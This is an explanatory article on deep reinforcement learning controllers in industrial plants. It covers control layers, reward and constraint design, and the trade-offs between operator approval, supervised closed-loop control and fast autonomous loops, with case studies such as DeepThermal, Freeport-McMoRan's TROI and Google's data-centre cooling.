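# Deep reinforcement learning in industrial control: human oversight and the case for fast autonomous action

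## How plants are controlled and where a learned controller fits

Industrial control uses automatic equipment to keep a physical process, such as a chemical reactor, a furnace or a robot arm, close to a desired state. Most of it runs on fixed rules that engineers write and tune by hand. In deep reinforcement learning, a newer method, software learns a rule by trying actions in a simulator or on the real equipment, receiving a numerical score for the results, and adjusting a neural network to improve the scores. Some plants, buildings and laboratories now use such networks to set temperatures, valve positions or the currents in magnet coils. Engineers disagree about how much a network should be allowed to do without human involvement, and much of the disagreement depends on where in the plant the network sits and how fast that part of the plant changes.

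### The layers of control

*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as using a process's inputs to counteract disturbances and keep its outputs close to their set-points. A set-point is a target value, such as 80 °C in a vessel. A disturbance is anything the controller cannot change, such as colder feed or a hot afternoon. The first large continuous plants were controlled by hand, with one operator per valve, which soon became impractical. Automatic controllers took over from the 1920s, and plants have since arranged them in layers.

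The bottom level consists of sensors and actuators, which are the valves, switches and motors that physically move something. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's handbook on protecting plant computers, describes the basic loop: a sensor sends a measurement to a controller, the controller computes a command from the measurement and the set-point, and an actuator carries it out. Electrical equipment at this level can be very fast. The survey *Reinforcement learning for hardware acceleration and system-level optimization* (2026) describes a single motor on a test bench whose torque, under a learned controller, followed a step in demand within about 5 milliseconds. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024) reports a learned controller at the KARA particle accelerator that computed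 each action in a few microseconds.

Above the actuators comes the regulatory layer, the fast conventional loops that move valves, pumps and drives to hold set-points. Its workhorse is the PID controller, which acts on the present error e (set-point minus measurement), the error's accumulated sum and its rate of change:

u = u₀ + K · (e + (1/τ₁) · ∫e dt + τ₂ · de/dt)

Here u is the command to the actuator, u₀ is a constant offset, and an engineer tunes K, τ₁ and τ₂. The sum removes errors that persist, and the rate of change damps the response. Seborg, in an older overview, *Automation and Control of Chemical and Petrochemical Plants*, estimates that PID and its two-term version make up 85 to 95 per cent of feedback loops in the process industries. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (AIChE, 2016) estimates that there are 5 billion PID loops worldwide. PID loops run on a distributed control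 system (DCS), a network of computers that divide a plant's loops among them, or on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), simpler computers that run individual machines.

Supervisory control coordinates many loops by changing their set-points. When automatic, it often uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises future control moves with an explicit model of the process. Above this there may be an optimisation layer, which picks the most profitable operating point given the cost of feed and energy and the value of the product.

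The control layers work on different timescales. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a regulatory layer that acts within seconds and an optimisation layer that acts every few hours or days. Seborg gives a fraction of a second for the fastest regulatory loops and one to four hours for the calculations that coordinate whole process units. Heating and ventilation in buildings fall in between. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) reports that room temperature and carbon dioxide change slowly enough to leave several minutes between adjustments.

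When an upper layer changes a set-point, the loop below needs time to reach it. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should respond 4 to 10 times more slowly than the one beneath. A simple loop covers 63 per cent of the distance to a new set-point in one time constant and about 98 per cent in four. At a ratio of 3 or less, the two layers start to interfere with each other and can oscillate. So if a regulatory loop has a time constant of 30 seconds, whatever writes its set-points should work on a scale of two to five minutes, however fast its computer is. A learned controller should therefore act slowly if it writes set-points, but need not if it replaces the regulatory loop.

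Skogestad also observes that industrial plants usually have no optimisation layer, and that people often make the decisions above the regulatory layer. A learned controller at that level may well be replacing an operator's habits, with no older algorithm to compare it against.

### Operators, alarms and the safety system

Operators watch the process on screens in a control room, change set-points, and can switch a loop to manual and move the valve themselves. The control system checks each measurement against fixed limits. According to Seborg, a minor breach puts a message on the operator's console, and a serious one shuts equipment down automatically. The automatic shutdown is an example of an interlock, which is fixed logic that blocks or stops an operation when a measurement crosses a limit.

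The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant widely used to test control methods, shows these parts together. In the version used in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), the regulatory layer adjusts 11 valves and a stirrer every 36 seconds. Separate interlock logic halts the whole plant if the reactor reaches 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C, or if the liquid level in any of three vessels passes its limits. The paper also allows for routine conditions that textbook diagrams omit, in which composition analysers are frequently out of service and operators leave advanced loops in manual.

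Hazardous plants add a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators and is used only to bring the process to a safe state. The process industry's standard for these systems is IEC 61511. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted its first edition as *Functional safety* (2003). The standard requires the ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless the control system itself meets the standard. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. If a function acts on demand, SIL 1 allows it to fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed, and SIL 4 between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

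The standard depicts this as nested rings of protection, with the control system innermost and the emergency services outermost. The operator has a role in three of the rings: supervising normal control, taking corrective action when an alarm sounds, and supervising efforts to limit the harm once an accident has begun. Handing the control loop to a learned controller removes the operator from only part of the innermost ring. It is harder to say whether someone who no longer runs the process can still do the other two jobs well.

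### Reinforcement learning

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with a reactor simplified to a small grid. One axis is temperature and the other is concentration, each divided into coarse levels such as low, medium and high. The reactor's state is the cell it occupies, and an action might be "high coolant flow". From medium temperature, that action moves the reactor to low temperature 90 per cent of the time, and a disturbance leaves it where it was the other 10 per cent.

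After every step the software receives a reward, a number that is higher the closer the reactor is to its target and the less energy it has used. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The software searches for a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action. Unlike a schedule of moves, a policy still specifies an action suited to the reactor's current state if the coolant fails to change it.

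A good action now may pay off only later, so the software maximises the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G(t) = r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a reward 100 seconds away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy over many thousands of trials to increase the average return.

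A table can hold the policy for a grid of a few cells. But a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, as Bloor and colleagues point out, and a table for that many variables would have more cells than any computer could store. A neural network therefore replaces the table. It takes measurements as input and outputs either an action or an estimate of how well each possible action would turn out. "Deep" refers to the network's several layers. The drawback is that the finished rule consists of thousands of numerical weights or more, whereas a PID controller has three settings.

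Exploring on a running plant means deliberately making bad moves, so most training happens in a simulator. Real equipment behaves somewhat differently, and engineers call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. As one remedy, Bloor and colleagues describe training at length on an approximate model and then continuing on the real process, batch by batch. Another source of training data is plant records, the logs of what operators and existing controllers did and what happened next. Training on records poses no risk to the plant, but they contain few examples of actions that no operator would take, so the software's predictions about those actions are guesses.

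### A tank with one valve

One example is a tank with a cross-section of 2 square metres. Liquid flows in through a valve and out to the next unit, which draws as much as it needs. The level should be 1.0 metre and becomes hazardous at 1.6 metres. A policy sets the inlet valve once a second.

The state is the level h, the present outflow q₂ and the last valve position. The level alone would not do, because the same level calls for different actions when the next unit is drawing hard and when it has stopped. The action is the new valve position u, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open), which determines the inflow q₁. With flows in cubic metres per second, the level one second later is

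h(t+1) = h(t) + (q₁ − q₂) / 2

and a reasonable reward is

r(t) = −(h(t+1) − 1.0)² − 0.1 · (u(t) − u(t−1))²

The first term penalises distance from the set-point, and the second penalises abrupt valve moves, which wear out the valve. If the level is 1.2 metres after a valve move of 0.2, the reward is −0.04 − 0.004 = −0.044.

This reward can favour briefly touching the hazardous limit over a longer but harmless deviation. One second at the 1.6-metre limit incurs a penalty of 0.36, while ten seconds at 1.2 metres incur 0.40. Adding a large penalty near the limit means someone must choose its size, and a policy can still run a small risk of incurring it. The alternative is to state the limit as a constraint, separate from the reward. The usual framework for constrained reinforcement learning enforces limits on average, so nine runs at 1.0 metre and one at 2.0 would satisfy a 1.6-metre limit,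 with an average of 1.1. Bloor and colleagues call this form typically insufficient for engineering and set out a stricter one, in which the level must be within bounds at each step with at least a stated probability.

Delay also complicates the state. Suppose the valve sits at the far end of a long pipe and a new position takes ten seconds to change the inflow. The three numbers in the state no longer determine what happens next, because ten earlier commands have yet to take effect. The designer has to add those commands to the state. Bloor and colleagues review work in which researchers did much the same for a polymerisation reactor.

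### Where a policy can attach

The decision layer is the software that chooses targets or actions for the controllers beneath it, and a policy can fill that role at different levels. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four designs for buildings, in which the policy tunes an existing PID loop, replaces it, works with MPC, or generates set-points and schedules. For oversight, a more useful distinction is whether the policy's output first reaches a person, a set-point or an actuator.

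On the tank, an advisory policy displays "inlet valve to 45 per cent" on the operator's screen, and the valve doesn't move until the operator enters the value. A policy that writes set-points might lower the target level to 0.9 metres before a surge and leave an ordinary PID controller to adjust the valve. A policy that drives the actuator sends the 45 per cent command directly to the valve. Tuning is similar to writing set-points, since the policy changes the PID controller's settings and the PID controller still controls the valve.

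*Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (2025) implements two ways of automatically controlling an air separation plant with a learned policy. One policy outputs control actions directly, while the other gives set-points to a model predictive controller, which calculates the actions at each step. The model predictive controller supplies knowledge of the plant that the policy would otherwise have to learn, but its simplified linear model can limit performance during large changes of operating point.

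Trade opinion favours keeping a conventional controller between the learned one and the actuators. Electronic Design's *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) calls direct control of actuators "rarely acceptable" in safety-critical industry. Laboratories are less cautious, and *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes a network on the EXL-50U fusion device that takes in three numbers about the plasma and returns adjustments for six magnet coils every millisecond.

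### Three arrangements and three times

In advisory mode, the learned controller recommends changes, and a person approves and enters each one. In a supervised closed loop, it acts on its own within set limits while an operator watches and can take over, usually by switching to a simpler fallback controller that the plant's staff already trust. In an unattended fast loop, it acts too quickly for anyone to review or interrupt a single action, though someone may still be present to stop the whole run.

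The arrangement does not depend on the point of attachment. The tank's valve policy could run in any of the three arrangements, and so could a policy that writes set-points to a very fast drive. Which arrangements are feasible depends mostly on time, and three quantities need to be distinguished.

Latency is the time from a measurement to the action based on it, including any wait for approval. On EXL-50U, the network takes 0.056 milliseconds on average to compute an action, and 0.413 at worst. In advisory mode this speed makes no practical difference, because if the operator takes five minutes to read and accept a recommendation, the latency is five minutes.

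Dead time is the delay before an action has any measurable effect. It comes from liquid travelling down pipes and from slow instruments. Seborg's example is a composition analysis that takes 15 minutes, during which neither a person nor a network can tell whether the last action worked.

Process safety time is the time between a failure and the hazardous event it causes if nothing intervenes. This definition comes from *Process Safety Time*, by the engineering users' association EEMUA, which follows the standard IEC 61508. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) notes that process safety time is a property of the process alone. A better controller therefore does not lengthen it. The tank has room for 1.2 cubic metres between its normal level and the hazardous one. If the valve sticks open and the inflow exceeds the outflow by 0.01 cubic metres per second, the process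 safety time is 120 seconds. Detecting the fault, deciding what to do and stopping the flow must all happen within that time.

### Oversight in training and in operation

People who ask for a human in the loop can mean oversight during training or during operation. During training, engineers write the reward, build the simulator, set the limits and decide when the policy is good enough to release. During operation, an operator may approve actions, watch them or do neither. A policy may have had months of scrutiny before release and none afterwards, or an operator may approve every move of a policy whose reward nobody ever examined.

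The difference matters most where the policy changes after release. Electronic Design describes continuous updating as characteristic of reinforcement learning, but the workflow it gives for most industrial deployments is more cautious: training in a simulated plant, extensive validation, limited learning on the real process, and ongoing monitoring. If the network's weights stay fixed after release, approving the policy amounts to approving in advance everything it will do. At the KARA accelerator, the controller learned on the live machine, so checking its policy one day gave little information about its policy the next.

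### Four views

According to NIST's guide, control system designers should consider that human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations, and that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably, which may make automatic controllers necessary. These considerations conflict when a process is both fast and dangerous, and learned controllers worsen the conflict because they are harder to check than a PID loop.

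Some people argue that a person should approve every change a learned controller proposes, because only someone who knows the plant can catch a bad recommendation in a situation the training didn't cover. Others would let the controller act by itself within fixed limits, with an operator watching and a fallback controller ready, because they think approving each change loses much of the benefit and adds little safety. For loops that run in milliseconds, some engineers argue that nobody can usefully supervise single actions, so the safeguards should be prior testing and runtime assurance, meaning automatic checks that replace an unsafe action before it reaches the equipment. Many control engineers would keep using PID and model predictive control, which they understand and can maintain, until a learned policy performs well enough to justify the trouble of switching.

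## The view that a person should approve every change

Some engineers treat advisory mode as a trial period before automatic control. Others would keep it permanently wherever a bad decision could injure someone or wreck equipment.

### The case for approval

The argument usually begins with accountability. After an overflow or a fire, investigators will ask who decided to open the valve and why. Unlike a neural network, a trained operator, who in some industries must hold a licence, can answer them. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, says in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that when software does something nobody can explain, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because keeping the plant safe and running is the operator's job. If operators must answer for the result, it seems reasonable to ask for their approval before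 the valve moves.

Operators also know things that the sensors do not show. Dave Strobhar, who specialises in operator performance, tells Chemical Processing about a broken fan belt on an air-cooled heat exchanger. The plant's conventional advanced controller would have reacted to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. The operator knew that the belt was the cause and that a repair was coming, adjusted the controller's model to hold the feed steady, and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes. On a similar unit, another operator saw the feed drop and could say only that the controller had done it. A learned policy would not detect a broken fan belt either, since no sensor measures the belt's condition. It would also not detect that a technician is working on a pump, or that a gauge has been reading too high since the morning.

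A policy newly trained in a simulator will make some bad recommendations. Each one would disturb the process in a closed loop, but in advisory mode it only wastes a minute of the operator's time unless the operator enters it.

Finally, each operator's decision to approve or reject a change is evidence about the policy. A system that makes one proposal every 15 minutes would collect about 35,000 judgements in a year of advisory operation, all made by people who know the plant, under real weather and equipment faults. The refining magazine PTQ (2026) describes a commercial platform whose controllers start in advisory mode so that operators can compare the software's guidance with their own intuition.

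### What CISA and its partners recommend

Government cybersecurity agencies also tend to favor human approval. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US and Australian agencies. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance covers machine learning, explicitly including reinforcement learning.

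The guidance's most direct instruction to plant owners is to "Limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". This falls short of a ban, and the guidance sets no threshold. It gives two reasons, safety concerns and latency limitations. The agencies warn that AI systems may miss strict timing requirements and that cloud connections add delay. But latency is an odd argument for human approval, because putting a person in the loop adds more delay. The timing problem is a better argument for keeping AI out of fast loops altogether.

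Elsewhere CISA and its partners suggest that recommendations from passive systems go through the plant's existing change-management process, which amounts to advisory mode. For active systems that directly influence control, they advise caution because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where AI is updating control logic, they recommend points where a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state. A controller that acts by itself and calls a person when two thermometers give different readings would fit this recommendation. CISA and its partners therefore favour human involvement but don't require a person to approve every change, and their guidance is voluntary.

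The agencies also state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning physical safety. They list practice among the benefits of human decisions, a benefit that advocates of approval tend to neglect. Oversight keeps people trained for an emergency, whereas people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

### One approval cycle

The tank from the previous section shows what approval involves. Suppose its inlet valve, which passes 0.02 cubic metres per second when fully open, is 50 per cent open. The level is 1.15 metres, above the set-point of 1.0 metre, and is rising by 1.5 centimetres a minute.

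The cycle starts when the software reads the level, the outflow and the valve position. It should check that these readings are recent and physically possible before the policy computes a proposal, in this case to close the valve to 45 per cent. Before displaying the proposal, the software can compare it with fixed limits and discard it if it falls outside them.

To help the operator decide, the display should show at least the present and proposed valve positions and a predicted effect, such as that at 45 per cent the level will fall by 1.5 centimetres a minute and reach the set-point in 10 minutes. A policy network outputs only the action, so the prediction has to come from a separate model of the tank. Reasons for the proposed change are harder to supply. AspenTech, which makes control software, sells an adviser called AVA for its model predictive controllers. According to Chemical Processing,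 AVA simulates several possible changes, ranks them by how close each comes to the operator's target, and lets the user trace each option back to its simulation. Dow's specialists tried it and felt it added little to the monitoring screens they already had. CISA and its partners call it an open question whether current tools for explaining deep networks are good enough for industrial control.

The operator can accept the proposal, change it or reject it. Suppose the operator knows that the level gauge reads 15 centimetres too high. The tank is then already at 1.0 metre, and the proposal would drain it to 0.85. The policy has responded correctly to its data, but only the operator knows that the data are wrong.

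After the operator accepts a value, either the operator or the software enters it in the distributed control system. In the strictest version, the operator types it in, which takes longer and allows typing errors but means the learned controller needs no write access to the plant. Imubit, a company that sells AI for process plants, treats having the software enter approved values as an intermediate stage between advice and closed-loop control.

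A useful log records the measurements, the policy version, the proposal, the decision and the reason for it, the value entered, and what the process did next. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. An investigator can then tell which moves the policy proposed and which the operator devised.

Proposals also need to expire. If the operator is busy and accepts after eight minutes, the level will have risen to 1.27 metres, and 45 per cent would take 18 minutes to bring it back. By then the policy might propose a larger cut. One rule could be to withdraw a proposal once the level has moved 3 centimetres from where it was when the policy made it. At the present rate that gives the operator two minutes, and it would give less if the level changed faster.

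### Moves, plans and vetoes

Approving each change gives the operator the most control, but if nobody responds, the valve stays where it is. That is usually harmless when the change is meant to save energy, but riskier when the liquid level in a tank is rising.

An operator can instead approve a plan or a range. On the tank, the operator might let the policy keep the valve anywhere between 40 and 50 per cent for the next hour. One decision then covers many moves, and the policy can respond to small disturbances immediately. But the operator has approved moves without seeing them, in conditions that nobody can fully predict. If the approval never expires, the arrangement becomes a supervised closed loop with limits. Having to renew it every hour makes someone look at the process and check whether the range still makes sense.

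Under a veto rule, the software announces the move and carries it out after, say, two minutes unless the operator objects. Silence now counts as consent, so a wrong recommendation is no longer free. Whether that is acceptable depends on what errors cost. Suppose that of the proposals nobody gets round to reviewing, a fraction p are wrong, that a right one gains B, and that a wrong one costs C. Waiting for approval gains nothing from these proposals. Acting on them gains, on average,

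(1 − p) · B − p · C

which is positive when C/B is less than (1 − p)/p. If 1 proposal in 20 is wrong, the veto rule pays as long as a wrong move costs less than 19 times what a right one gains. A slightly wasteful fan speed easily meets that condition. A move that could shut down a boiler to save half a per cent of its fuel for an hour does not.

### Advisory systems in working plants

The best-documented advisory system that uses deep reinforcement learning runs in coal-fired power stations. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, trained a policy on one to two years of plant records and a simulator learned from them, then installed it at four stations in China. The system uses data from more than 800 sensors to recommend values for about 100 valves, baffles and other controls, which the designers merged into 30 to 50 actions. Its reward weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and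 lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2.

Operators see two numbers for each control, the current value and, below it, the recommended one. The screen marks a large gap between them in red and a medium gap in yellow. The designers laid out the screens to match each station's existing control system, and operators can type in facts that no sensor provides, such as the chemistry of the coal. So the policy can sometimes receive the knowledge that advocates of approval care about as input, at least when the designers have foreseen the need for it.

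In six reported tests, most lasting between one and one and a half hours, operators followed the recommendations, and the peak gain in efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues estimate that an improvement of half a per cent would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. The evidence is thin because each test compares a station's highest efficiency with its efficiency an hour earlier, and there was no parallel run without the recommendations. The paper doesn't report how often operators follow the advice in ordinary shifts.

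DeepThermal also illustrates why approval can matter for safety. Its training caps the expected total penalty for breaching pressure, temperature and load limits. A policy can stay under that cap and still propose a move that would immediately breach the pressure limit. The operator can stop that move before it reaches the boiler.

An acceptance rate is available for a copper mill in Bagdad, Arizona, though its software did not use reinforcement learning. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan built the system, called TROI, in 2018 with the consulting firm McKinsey. It combined decision trees, which predicted the mill's performance, with an algorithm that searched for better control settings. According to McKinsey's *Inside a mining company’s AI transformation*, TROI at first issued recommendations every 12 hours, once per shift, and later every three hours. Metallurgists reviewed each plan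 as a whole set of settings, chose which settings to accept, and passed those to the operators. They typed in their reasons for rejecting any others.

In these reviews, the team traced some bad recommendations to errors in TROI's logic and others to faulty sensors. By early December the metallurgists were accepting more than 80 per cent of the recommendations. In the fourth quarter the mill processed over 85,000 tons of ore a day, 10 per cent more than in the third, and the share of copper recovered rose by one percentage point. McKinsey Quarterly's *Freeport-McMoRan turns data into value* reports that the company then extended the system to its other mines in the Americas, with recommendations every one to three hours depending on the site.

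But the staff resisted the most valuable recommendation. TROI kept predicting that the mill would produce more copper if it received more ore per minute. The staff worried that a faster pace might shrink the ore stockpile below its customary minimum, though nobody knew whether that minimum helped. For weeks they followed other recommendations and gained little. When managers ordered the faster rate on 19 October, copper production immediately rose by 5 per cent. Much of the credit belongs to the people who blasted, hauled and crushed the extra ore, and McKinsey has an obvious interest in telling a success story. Still, the episode shows that human review can block good advice as well as bad.

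*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) warns that even a well-performing agent may run equipment very differently from the familiar rules, which may make operators less willing to accept it. This may be a general problem with approval, since reviewers who judge proposals by their resemblance to current practice will tend to approve those that depart least from it.

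Chemical plants are adopting advisory systems too. *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (Evonik, 2026) describes COMPAS, which Evonik's Oxeno business uses at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. COMPAS shows its recommendations on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. Engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models on the results. Evonik calls this grey-box modelling and does not describe it as reinforcement learning. In the first applications, steam consumption per unit of product fell by around 6 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8 per cent. Evonik is taking the same advisory approach in Singapore. *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (GlobeNewswire, 2026) announced that operators there will receive insights from Imubit's models in "open-loop format", meaning that the models do not control the plant.

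### What an acceptance rate shows

An acceptance rate of 80 per cent sounds like a grade for the software, but it describes the software and its reviewers together. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) offers a way to express this. Let r be the recommended action, a the action the person actually takes, and x the state of the system. The person's behaviour is a probability P(a | r, x), and each action has a cost ℓ(a, x). The expected cost of displaying r is then the sum, over every action the person might take, of

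P(a | r, x) · ℓ(a, x)

The plant's results therefore depend on P as well as on the policy, and may change considerably if the person leaves the loop. Suppose that operators accept 80 of 100 proposals, each of which saves one unit of energy, and reject 20 that would each have wasted three. The plant saves 80 units with the operators but would save only 20 without them. The log contains only the 80 successes, because the operators never carried out the rejected proposals. If the rejected proposals had been good, like the faster mill rate at Bagdad, the log would instead understate how much the policy could save on its own.

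Engineers can recover some of the missing information by replaying rejected proposals in a simulator, or by trying a few of them when the stakes are low. The Bagdad metallurgists occasionally tried settings that looked questionable to see whether they worked. The reasons people type when they reject a proposal also help. "Pump under repair" is little evidence against the policy's judgement in normal conditions, while "would flood the column" is a serious complaint.

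### When approval takes too much work

The best-known argument against approving every change comes from Google's data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors there. One group of networks predicted energy efficiency, and two more predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommended action would not break an operating limit. The networks learned to predict from past data, so this was not reinforcement learning either. In a test at a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent.

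People vetted and implemented the recommendations. Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators had learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. 9to5Google adds that operators wanted finer adjustments, made more often and with fewer mistakes. Google responded by giving a new version direct control.

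The complaint is strong evidence about workload, since it came from the operators whose judgement the approval step is meant to draw on. It is weaker evidence that their review was unnecessary, because they had already seen the recommendations in practice and learned from them, and because a badly adjusted cooling plant is easier to correct than a runaway reactor.

One reply from defenders of approval is that it can be temporary. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators at a Japanese plant run by ENEOS Materials spent six months reviewing a learned controller's proposals and entering the ones they accepted before the company let it act alone. Temporary approval answers the objection about labour, but it gives up part of the original case for approval. Six months of review can show how well a policy performs, but it offers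 no protection when a fan belt breaks in the fourth year, and it doesn't settle who is responsible for decisions made after the review ends. Someone who accepts temporary approval must think that limits and supervision can deal with both problems.

The other reply is to reserve approval for large moves. DeepThermal's red and yellow markings already sort recommendations by size, and a plant could let the policy make small changes itself and require a person's approval for large ones. But small moves can add up. If the tank's policy may shift the valve by 1 percentage point without approval, ten shifts in the same direction move it by 10. The threshold should therefore apply to the total change since a person last approved the position. Reviewers would also need enough time to investigate each large proposal, because people who approve a long run of good proposals may stop checking them, a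 tendency called automation bias. At Bagdad, people argued for weeks over the largest departure from custom, which was possible because the mill could keep running on its old settings meanwhile.

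## The view that the controller may act within limits under supervision

Most of the automation in a plant already runs without approval. Operators supervise PID loops and step in only when one performs poorly. Supporters of the supervised closed loop would treat a learned controller similarly. The controller would make the frequent small adjustments, while people would set the limits on its actions and could take over at any time.

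### The case for supervision

The main practical argument for this view is workload. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 moves a day. An operator who spent one minute reviewing each move would need nearly five hours a day. At five minutes each, the reviews would take all 24 hours, and every proposal would be one full cycle out of date by the time its review ended.

Limits also let engineers work out in advance how much time a person would have to step in. Suppose the next unit draws 0.009 cubic metres per second from the tank of the earlier sections, which is what the inlet valve supplies at 45 per cent open, and the policy may move the valve only between 40 and 50 per cent. If the policy goes wrong and holds the valve at 50 per cent, the level rises by 3 centimetres a minute and reaches the hazardous mark from its set-point in 20 minutes. Without the limit, the policy could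 open the valve fully, and the level would reach that mark in under two minutes.

The same limit does harm if the next unit suddenly stops drawing. The right response is to shut the valve, but the policy can't set it below 40 per cent, and the level reaches the hazardous mark in two and a half minutes. A plant that limits a learned controller in this way therefore needs a separate safeguard, such as an interlock, that can shut the valve completely.

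Critics can reply that a PID loop is a poor precedent. An engineer can predict what its three settings will do, whereas a network may behave well for months and then respond oddly to an unfamiliar combination of readings. Supervision also changes the operator's responsibility from approving each move to noticing trouble and acting in time, which is harder to do well when nothing has gone wrong for weeks.

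### Direct control at Google

Google's data centres switched from advice to supervised control in 2017. Gamble and Gao describe the new version, in which software in the cloud takes a snapshot of thousands of sensors every five minutes. Deep neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the software picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfy the safety constraints. It sends the chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again before carrying them out.

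Google lists eight safeguards. Two apply before an action reaches the equipment. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence, and the cloud software and the local system each check the chosen action against their own limits. While the controller runs, the system continuously monitors whether the plant is staying within its constraints and keeps the cloud and the site in constant communication. The other four apply when something goes wrong. The system automatically switches to a neutral state if the controller breaks a constraint, and it makes the transfer smoothly so that the equipment doesn't jolt. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and a human override always takes precedence over the AI.

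The operators write the constraints in the cloud software and can leave AI control at any time. Google also confined the controller to a narrower operating range than the plant could physically use. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gives up some savings for reliability, and say that Google would widen the range as the technology matured. People can therefore adjust the permitted range as they gain experience, an option that advisory mode lacks.

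According to Google, efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline when autonomous control began and about 30 per cent better nine months later. A historical baseline cannot separate the controller's contribution from other changes at the sites during those months. But the operators saw the controller find methods they had not taught it. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, says it used winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

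### How BCOOLER chooses an action

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of controller more fully. The researchers adapted Google's approach to two sites outside the company, one a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site their algorithm, BCOOLER, ran a chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the buildings' air and releases the heat through outdoor cooling towers. The existing controller was a set of hand-written rules from Trane, which supplied the building management system.

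BCOOLER reads 50 measurements every five minutes and chooses 12 values, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. Its reward is the negative of the plant's energy use. It must stay within 59 limits on its actions, such as a lowest permitted temperature setting, and 24 limits on what the sensors read afterwards. The software can guarantee the limits on actions by never sending an action that breaks one, but whether a sensor reading stays within its limit depends on the weather, the load and the accuracy of a prediction.

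The predictions come from ten neural networks with the same design, each trained from a different random start. For any proposed action, each network predicts the average power use over the next 15 minutes and the most extreme value that each constrained sensor will reach. BCOOLER computes the mean of the ten predictions, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which is large when the networks disagree. It then chooses an action in three steps.

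First, the software generates about 100,000 candidate actions that obey all the limits on actions, most of them close to the present settings. It then discards every candidate for which

μ(sensor) + α · σ(sensor) > u

where u is the upper limit on that sensor and α sets how cautious the controller is. Luo and colleagues used α = 1. From the candidates that remain, it normally takes the one with the lowest value of

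μ(energy) + α · σ(energy)

so disagreement counts against an action here as well. An invented example with three candidates and an upper limit of 7.2 °C on the temperature of the supply water shows the effect.

| Candidate | Highest water temperature, °C (μ, σ) | μ + σ | Energy score (μ, σ) | μ + σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8, 0.2 | 7.0 | 41, 1 | 42 |
| B | 7.0, 0.3 | 7.3 | 38, 1 | 39 |
| C | 6.9, 0.1 | 7.0 | 40, 3 | 43 |

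Option B would use the least energy, and its mean predicted temperature is within the limit, but the software discards it because the networks' temperature predictions differ too much. Option C has a lower mean predicted energy use than option A, but the software chooses A because the networks' predictions for it are less uncertain.

BCOOLER explores in 5 per cent of its decisions, or about 14 a day. When exploring, it still discards actions that it predicts will break a limit, but it subtracts the energy spread instead of adding it, then picks an action at random, with lower scores more likely to be picked. C now scores 37 and A scores 40, so C becomes the more likely choice. Trying uncertain actions that look promising produces data that improve later predictions. An operator in advisory mode would have little reason to approve such actions, since their main benefit is information.

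The spread measures disagreement among the networks, not error. Ten networks trained on the same poor data can agree on a wrong answer. Luo and colleagues had a version of this problem. Trane's rules had always produced the same response to the same conditions, so the historical records contained little variety, and early versions of the networks made predictions from the state alone, regardless of the proposed action. Such a network predicts the same temperature for every candidate, so the filter passes all of them or none. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the fault, because the predictions fitted the records well.

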